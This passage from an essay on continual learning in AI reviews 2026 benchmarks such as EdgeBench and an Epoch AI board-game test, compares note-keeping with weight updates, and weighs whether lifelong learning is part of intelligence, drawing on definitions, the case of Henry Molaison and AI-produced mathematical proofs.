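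GPT-6 Astra shows how a high score can come from something other than steady learning. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page on one of its researchers, the model achieved all 21 objectives in more than half its attempts, mainly by using one very powerful card that let it avoid most problems with fatigue and travel. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure skill at the whole game. The ban is reasonable but not entirely neutral. The best human player had used the same card, and discovering through practice that one card solves most of the game is a very useful thing to learn.

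Small changes to the set-up can also matter as much as practice. In one experiment, GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher, a gain of almost three objectives, when it summarised its history sooner, while Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower with the same change. A separate audit by Generality Labs in July found that the benchmark might measure continual learning but probably underestimated what models could do. Agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch AI declined to make agents tidy their notes regularly, because it considers tidying them part of the ability it wants to measure.

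Epoch AI tried giving models 18 practice games instead of ten, but stopped doing so in September because the extra games made surprisingly little difference. It stopped before testing the models that Ou singles out, so nobody knows whether those would keep improving with more practice.

### Three days on one problem

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) reports more encouraging results, using older models than Ou's. Its 134 tasks include scientific data analysis, software engineering, mathematical proofs and professional reports. The average task takes a human expert 57 hours. An agent works on one task for at least 12 hours, runs its own tests, and can submit its work to a hidden judge for a score or comments. Five models produced about 38,000 hours of work.

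All five kept improving. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, while GPT-5.5 went from 36.8 to 48.4. These figures record the best result so far, so they cannot fall. Averaged over all the tasks, progress closely followed what the researchers call a log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, Smax is the ceiling the curve approaches, tmid is the time needed to get halfway there, and β sets how sharply the score rises. Suppose the ceiling is 60, the halfway time is two hours and β is 1.

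| Hours of work | Score | Points added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 15 | |
| 2 | 30 | 15 |
| 6 | 45 | 15 |
| 18 | 54 | 9 |
| 54 | 57.9 | 3.9 |

Each row gives the agent three times as long as the one before. The agent gains as much between two and six hours as it did between 40 minutes and two hours, and after that each tripling brings a smaller gain.

The researchers explain the shape by treating a task as many small parts, each worth some points. Finished parts help the agent with related ones, as a program that reads the data correctly makes it possible to test the analysis. Progress is slow at first because few parts are finished, and slow at the end because few remain. If x is the finished share of the task, then

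rate of progress = β x (1 − x)

The rate is per unit of the logarithm of time, on the assumption that each step up in difficulty multiplies how much the agent has to search. Solving this equation gives the curve above.

The fit is very good, with an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the rest of the 12-hour runs to within a point. But three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid, so there is little reason in the data to prefer this explanation over others. The curve also describes an average over many tasks. Progress on individual tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps, so the curve would be a poor guide to how one agent will do on one project. There is also less evidence about very long runs, since only two models worked for 72 hours, on 18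 of the tasks.

In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 during the run, but only 27 of the 224 versions it submitted in 12 hours noticeably improved its best score. The largest jump came after the judge's feedback showed that its estimates of how the two black holes moved were the weakest part. GPT-5.5 then worked only on those estimates for an hour and raised their score from 64 to 89.

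A best score can also rise by luck, because an agent that makes many attempts will probably do well on one of them. To check for this, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts with nothing carried over. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. This shows that the continuous agent did more than try repeatedly. But it also kept its unfinished work, so it may have scored higher because it had more time to complete a solution, not because it learned.

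The researchers also report that learning speed has doubled about every three months. They measured it as the average number of points a model gained in its first two hours on 18 tasks, chosen because all the models started with scores of about 7. This average rose roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on their earlier work, so the gains did not come only from submitting more often.

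Similar starting scores make the comparison fairer, but they don't fully separate learning from ability, because a better programmer can fix more of a program in two hours without learning faster from mistakes. The trend covers only about seven months and cannot continue for long on these tasks, because a model that starts at 7 can gain at most about 93 points.

### When notes are enough and when weights must change

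Unlike the tests above, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares keeping notes with changing the model's weights. It tries eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Two of its tests were described earlier: in one, the model moved between unrelated subjects, and in the other, it learned changed facts from Wikipedia. The remaining tests dealt with slow trends and with situations that the model itself had created.

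| Kind of change | New instructions or notes | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated subjects in turn | Learned finance fast, then lost nearly all of the gain | The best method kept all three subjects at or above their starting level |
| Facts that change from month to month | Learned the most new facts but lost some old ones | One method learned new facts and kept old ones, while others damaged them |
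| Slow, noisy trends in company reports | Got worse at predicting later years | The best method improved on later years |
| Steps that depend on the agent's earlier actions | Helped at every length | Helped at every length |

For the slow trends, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. At first, it was right about half the time. SDFT, which changes the model's weights, raised its accuracy on years it had not yet seen to about 62 per cent. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, added general advice about financial analysis that did not help with later years. The useful signal was spread across many reports, with little in each, and perhaps nobody could have reduced it to a short list of rules. But by the end of the sequence there were few later years left to test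 on, so the 62 per cent figure could easily be partly due to chance.

Changing the weights did not always work well either. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, did well with changed facts, raising accuracy on them by 6.2 points in one month without lowering accuracy on old ones. It did badly with share prices, because luck affects them so much that the method often rewarded the wrong reasoning. SDFT, by contrast, was good at building up weak evidence but tended to retain outdated facts.

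In the last test, an agent carried out chains of actions in an imitation of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. With a model of 32 billion weights, a playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised the success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. A smaller model never completed a three-step chain without training, but reached 40.0 per cent after the researchers trained it on successful examples. But those examples came from a stronger model, so the smaller one was copying it more than learning from its own experience. Both approaches helped less as the chains grew longer, and even the trained model completed only 6.7 per cent of the ten-step chains.

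Notes therefore worked best for things someone could write down, such as a new fact or a procedure. New weights helped more when the model had to combine weak evidence from many examples, or keep one skill while it learned another. Notes damaged old knowledge partly because GEPA chose its new instructions by how well the model answered questions about changed facts, without testing it on the unchanged ones. A developer could add that test fairly easily.

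The researchers warn that larger models may behave differently, and the board-game results support the warning. Epoch AI has observed that more capable models take better notes and learn more from them. Methods that rely on notes may therefore improve with each new model, even if nobody finds a better way to update weights.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The age of the models explains some of the disagreement. Continual Learning Bench tested GPT-5.4, while Ou's board-game results come from models released months later. But EdgeBench reported rapid learning in the same month that Epoch AI reported none, and both tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Those two results must differ mainly because the tests differ.

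EdgeBench gives an agent much clearer feedback than Earthborne Rangers does. In EdgeBench, the agent can change one part of a program, submit the result and find out within minutes whether the score rose. In Earthborne Rangers, it makes a long series of choices before a game ends and has to discover which objectives count. A poor score does not show whether the deck, the route or one careless turn caused it. Most office work probably falls between the two, since a customer may complain at once about a rude reply but take months to leave over bad advice.

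A longer run helps only if the agent can still find something new to learn and keep track of it. Opus 4.8 reached three quarters of its 12-hour EdgeBench score in the first two hours, and extra board games hardly helped. An agent can also learn quickly in a short run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than people to complete levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

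Tests also differ in how much earlier work can help with later work. In EdgeBench, the agent spends every hour on the same project, so almost anything it discovers remains useful. In Continual Learning Bench, the questions change but the database stays largely the same. The three subjects that Qwen3-8B learned in turn were chosen to have little in common, so little could transfer between them, and the test mainly measured what the model forgot.

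Some newer tests progress more clearly from one piece of work to the next. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and a system must pass one level to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. However, these scores do not measure how much a system improves with experience. A system may fail the fourth level because it learned nothing from the first three, or because the fourth is too hard for it.

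Other researchers have designed tests that compare agents drawing on experience with agents starting fresh. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), agents attempt five sequences of 100 problems both in order, with a growing library of skills, and independently. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which includes recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compares agents that remember earlier games in different ways with a version that forgets everything between games.

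Whether any of this counts as lifelong learning depends on what the system carries over to other tasks. An EdgeBench agent that spends 12 hours on gravitational waves brings nothing from that work to its next project. It has learned a good deal about one task, but Silver, Yang and Li's definition requires transfer across many. The board-game agents carry their notes from one game to the next, but they always play the same game. Continual Learning Bench comes closer, although each of its sequences stays within a single job. Nobody checks whether learning to navigate an unfamiliar database makes a system quicker at forecasting furniture sales.

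*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, from November 2026, describes a test that comes closer still. Each task is a complete machine-learning research project with a fixed budget. The agent forms ideas, runs experiments and chooses a final solution. The researchers measure how experience from earlier projects changes where the agent starts on the next one, what it tries and how well it does. This is the kind of transfer Thrun looked for in the 1990s, though all the projects are machine-learning research.

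## Is learning over time part of what intelligence means?

Suppose a frozen model did every job better than any person but never improved with practice. Chen and Liu write that a system without lifelong learning "cannot be considered truly intelligent", which implies that this model would not be intelligent.

### The argument in steps

Advocates rarely write out the whole argument. Pieced together from Weng and colleagues and from Chen and Liu, it goes roughly like this:

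1. A system is truly intelligent only if it can cope with new situations about as well as people can.
2. The world keeps producing situations that nobody foresaw when the system was built.
3. No system can cope with all of these using only what it learned beforehand, so it has to learn from them.
4. It cannot go on coping unless it keeps what it learns and uses it later.
5. A frozen model does not keep what it learns.
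6. Therefore, a frozen model is not truly intelligent.

The first step is a definition. The next three are empirical. Hardly anyone disputes the second, that the world keeps producing surprises. Patel and Lambert disagree about the third, because Lambert thinks a model can handle new work with what it already knows plus enough context. The fourth is false for any system that can work things out again each time with little computation. The fifth is partly empirical and partly a matter of definition, because it depends on whether the model's notes count as part of the system.

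Even if every step is true, the argument doesn't show that a frozen model would be unintelligent no matter how well it performed, because the conclusion depends on the model failing to cope. If a frozen model did cope, the third or fourth step would be false, or the model's notes would count as part of it, and the conclusion would no longer follow. To reach the stronger conclusion, an advocate has to define intelligence differently, as continued learning itself rather than the competence that learning produces.

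Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, makes a similar argument about the word "learning", suggesting that combining new knowledge with old could be part of its definition. Erden calls "in-context learning" a misnomer because nothing in the model changes permanently. Ordinary usage is looser, since a person can learn a phone number just long enough to dial it. And if Erden is right, it follows only that a frozen model doesn't learn, not that it isn't intelligent.

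### Four definitions and what they imply for a frozen model

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They express it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ,π), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The formula defines an agent's intelligence as its average success across all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so the formula is an ideal rather than a practical test.

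Take the office assistant that has to send contracts to the right team, with invented values for three possible offices.

| Office | K | Weight | V if it always picks legal | V if it repeats what worked last time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal always approves | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Purchasing always approves | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.99 |
| The team changes at random each month | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.975 |
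| Weighted total | | | 0.141 | 0.278 |

The second assistant scores about twice as high, although only the record it applies its rule to changes, not the rule itself. A frozen language model that reads its own history works the same way, so it could score well as long as it can use that history. Under the formula, the agent also starts afresh in each environment, so carrying knowledge from one task to the next raises its score only if both tasks belong to the same environment.

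In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. He objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. By his definition, if two programs play chess equally well but one needed a hundred games to learn and the other a hundred million, the first is more intelligent, other things being equal.

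Chollet built a test on this idea, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with far more computation. On a harder version released in March 2025, o3 scored about 3 per cent, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 per cent in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. The leading models scored below 1 per cent at its launch, though GPT-6 Astra later completed levels more efficiently than people.

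These scores suggest that Chollet's definition doesn't exclude frozen models. The models learned unfamiliar rules from a few examples or a short period of play, with no lasting change to their weights. Developers may have trained them on many similar puzzles, which would count as experience and lower their efficiency. But the definition doesn't require a system to retain what it learns.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives a separate score for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities taken from psychologists' research on human intelligence, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics,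 where GPT-4 had 4 out of 10, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage.

Both models are old now, but the arithmetic still applies. A model that was perfect at everything else but stored nothing would score 90 per cent, so on this definition a frozen model can come close to general intelligence but can't reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a total would be misleading, because a kind of amnesia would severely limit what the system could do. They also regard a very long context window as a way of covering up the missing ability.

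*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The range must include learning new skills. But the ranking depends only on what a system can do, so a model with frozen weights could qualify if it picked up new skills from its input or its notes. The paper classed ChatGPT, whose weights were frozen, as an "emerging" AGI, the lowest level of AGI.

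None of the four definitions supports Chen and Liu's wording. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest, and even they would only deduct 10 points.

### A person who could form almost no new memories

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008, had severe epilepsy. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville treated it by removing part of the inner temporal lobes on both sides of his brain. The operation reduced his seizures but left him almost unable to form lasting memories of facts and events. He could hold a conversation, then fail to recognise the other person a few minutes after they left the room.

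Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, above average and slightly higher than before the operation. He could reason, understand jokes and do crosswords. If continued learning were part of what intelligence means, the operation should have made him much less intelligent, but nobody who tested him described him that way.

An advocate can reply that Molaison had learned for 27 years before the operation, and that his intelligence depended on it. This is true, but it makes intelligence depend on past learning, and a frozen model also learned during its training. The reply would work if learning tasks one after another, as a child does, produced something that training on them all together could not. Experiments would have to show this, since it doesn't follow from the meaning of "intelligence".

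Another reply is that Molaison never stopped learning completely. Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he didn't remember trying it before. He could also eventually draw the floor plan of a house he had moved into after the operation. So he isn't a clean example of intelligence without learning. Still, researchers judged him intelligent from the way he reasoned and talked, and they probably would not have changed their minds if he had failed to improve at tracing stars. Drexler's imagined scientist, who can form no long-term memories, avoids this complication, but nobody has tested such a person.

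The case of someone who had this kind of amnesia from the start of life would tell us more. In 1997 the neuropsychologist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with damage to the hippocampus, one of the structures Molaison had largely lost. The damage happened at birth in one of them, at age four in another and at age nine in the third. They could not reliably remember what had happened that day, but they went to ordinary schools, learned to read, and had roughly normal factual knowledge. Their cases support neither side, because they were intelligent but had also plainly kept learning.

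Molaison's life does support the milder claim that a machine needs lifelong learning for general competence. He could not live on his own, and he would have been unable to do a job that required remembering last week's decisions. But he was intelligent, so his case makes it much harder to argue that a machine needs lifelong learning to be intelligent at all.

### How AI systems solved open problems in 2026

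The mathematical results of 2026 are a second test, because people have long treated hard mathematics as a clear sign of intelligence. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, lists a well-known conjecture about distances between points in May, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September, hundreds of results in October, and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Whether these results count against the strong claim depends on how the systems worked.

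The October results come closest to the work of a system that learns nothing from one task to the next. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, and most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. An agent that receives one problem, works on it and stops has no chance to apply what it found to the next one. It may well learn a good deal during those hours, by trying an approach and rereading its failed attempt, but it doesn't have to retain any of it.

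An earlier result came from a different way of working. The zeros of a certain function, the points where it equals zero, are closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros lie on one line. In August 2026, a Claude model proved that at least two thirds of them do, in the limit as one counts more and more. Claude is listed as the author of the paper, *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros on the critical line*, and wrote a longer account of the work from its logs, Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*.

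The work took a little over two days. One copy of the model acted as coordinator and launched about sixty others, each of which saw only a written brief and the files it was told to read. An earlier session, with roughly a thousand short-lived agents, had produced a list of 106 ideas that survived review. The coordinator read the list, decided that none of the ideas was even a partial proof, and then used it only to stop agents from repeating old work. By this account, nothing in the final arguments came from the earlier session, although it isn't possible to tell from the logs whether reading the list helped prompt a later idea.

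Within the session, results did build on one another:

1. One agent tried to construct an object that would have settled the whole hypothesis. It failed, but described the obstacle precisely.
2. Twelve hours later, after the human user asked for more ideas, the coordinator saw a possible use for the obstacle and briefed a new agent to try it.
3. That agent found that the suggested route led nowhere, turned the idea around, and proved that at least half of the zeros are on the line.
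4. The user asked for two thirds. Another agent, with a new brief, found the inequality that made this possible.

This is a limited kind of cumulative learning. It happened within one project, and the agents passed on what they knew in writing. The account describes no changes to the model's weights. It is also one model's reconstruction of its own work, so it is better evidence of who passed what to whom than of why the coordinator had an idea.

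Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He and Claude had produced it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the proof was correct.

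In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he contributed the plan to combine two ideas that both appeared in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right setting for the real problem. Near the end, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline of the advances runs from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November. Torres mentions months of repeated, expert-guided work in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

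The most famous result is the weaker test, because a person who had spent a career learning number theory worked alongside the model and could carry lessons from one week to the next. These accounts don't make clear whether Claude also kept its own notes between sessions. The October results are less famous but better evidence, because most of them came from an agent working alone on one problem.

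They are strong evidence that a system can do original intellectual work without first accumulating experience on the job. They are weaker evidence about jobs in general, because the rules of mathematics don't change from month to month, the work doesn't depend on a colleague's unstated preferences, and a computer can often check the answer. Williams raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, in which case models might prove great theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

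Someone who defines intelligence as continued learning can accept all these proofs and still deny that the model is intelligent. But they would have to say that solving hundreds of open problems takes no intelligence, and few people use the word that way.

### The case against frozen skills

Some critics argue that a set of fixed skills, however large, is not general intelligence, because having a skill normally includes being able to adjust it. If a professional video-game player meets a strange new strategy, we expect the player to lose a few games and then work out how to counter it. In these critics' view, a program that can't do this has only copied the player's results.

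Their best example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It first imitated records of human games, then played against versions of itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years, by one estimate. Someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. It stopped learning once its training ended. Some leading players suspected that its win rate levelled off because the same few opponents played it repeatedly and learned its habits. A program like this may surprise an opponent and win a five-game match, but still lose a hundred-game series played over a month.

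The critics add that many jobs could never supply so much data. Recordings of psychotherapy are scarce because the sessions are private, and hardly anyone has filmed how to use an obscure factory tool. Erden similarly argues that no model can learn from data missing from its training set. Erden thinks this may not matter much for routine tasks but is a serious barrier to expanding human knowledge.

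Kriuk grants that very large models can handle a very wide range of tasks, but calls this "broader narrow intelligence" because their structure stays fixed. In Kriuk's example, a language model remains a language model even when the problem suits a decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no questions). This example is not very persuasive, since a model with access to a computer can write a decision tree and run it. Kriuk's own standard also differs from lifelong learning, since it is based on how many settings people still have to choose for the system.

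The critics are right about AlphaStar, but part of their case is out of date. Late in 2025, one could still argue that language models had been trained on nearly everything written and had never produced a correct new idea in any field, which suggested that they could barely generalise. That argument no longer holds after the results of October 2026, which also limit Erden's point. A model can't learn facts that are missing from its data, but it can derive new results from the facts it has, and most work in mathematics is of this kind.

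The point about adapting to change holds up better, though newer results have weakened it. On ARC-AGI-3 and in Epoch AI's board game, recent models with fixed weights improved at unfamiliar tasks within a few games or levels, rather than after thousands of years of play. Nobody has shown that they could keep improving against human opponents who were also adapting to them.

This argument is also about speed, so it is a poor argument for lifelong learning. A system that kept learning for decades at AlphaStar's pace would still learn far too slowly to satisfy these critics. A system that mastered each new game in an hour and soon forgot it would adapt as fast as they want, but it would not meet the 2013 definition of a lifelong learner.

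### How much of the dispute is about a word?

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing a dispute by barring both sides from using the disputed word and seeing whether they still disagree about anything.

Suppose two people disagree about whether the model behind the October results is intelligent. Both accept that it solved problems that had defeated mathematicians, and that an agent reset after finishing one problem would start the next without having learned anything from the first. If they couldn't use the word "intelligent", they would have nothing left to argue about as far as those results are concerned, so to that extent they disagree only about what the word means.

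They may still disagree about what such a model could do elsewhere. One may expect it to run an office for ten years using its notes, while the other expects it to make the same kinds of mistake in the tenth year as in the first. Their disagreement is about the empirical steps of the argument, that new situations require new learning and that the learning has to last. It doesn't depend on what "intelligence" means, and they could settle it by observing how the model performs in the office over those years.

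They may also disagree about what researchers should try to build. Saying that a system that has stopped learning is not truly intelligent can be a way of urging people to work on systems that keep learning. Siegelmann was running a research programme when she made her version of the claim, and Liu has spent years asking the field to take lifelong learning more seriously. Such statements can be sensible advice even if they are wrong about what "intelligent" means. But whether to follow the advice depends on what lifelong learners could do that frozen models can't, which no definition can establish.
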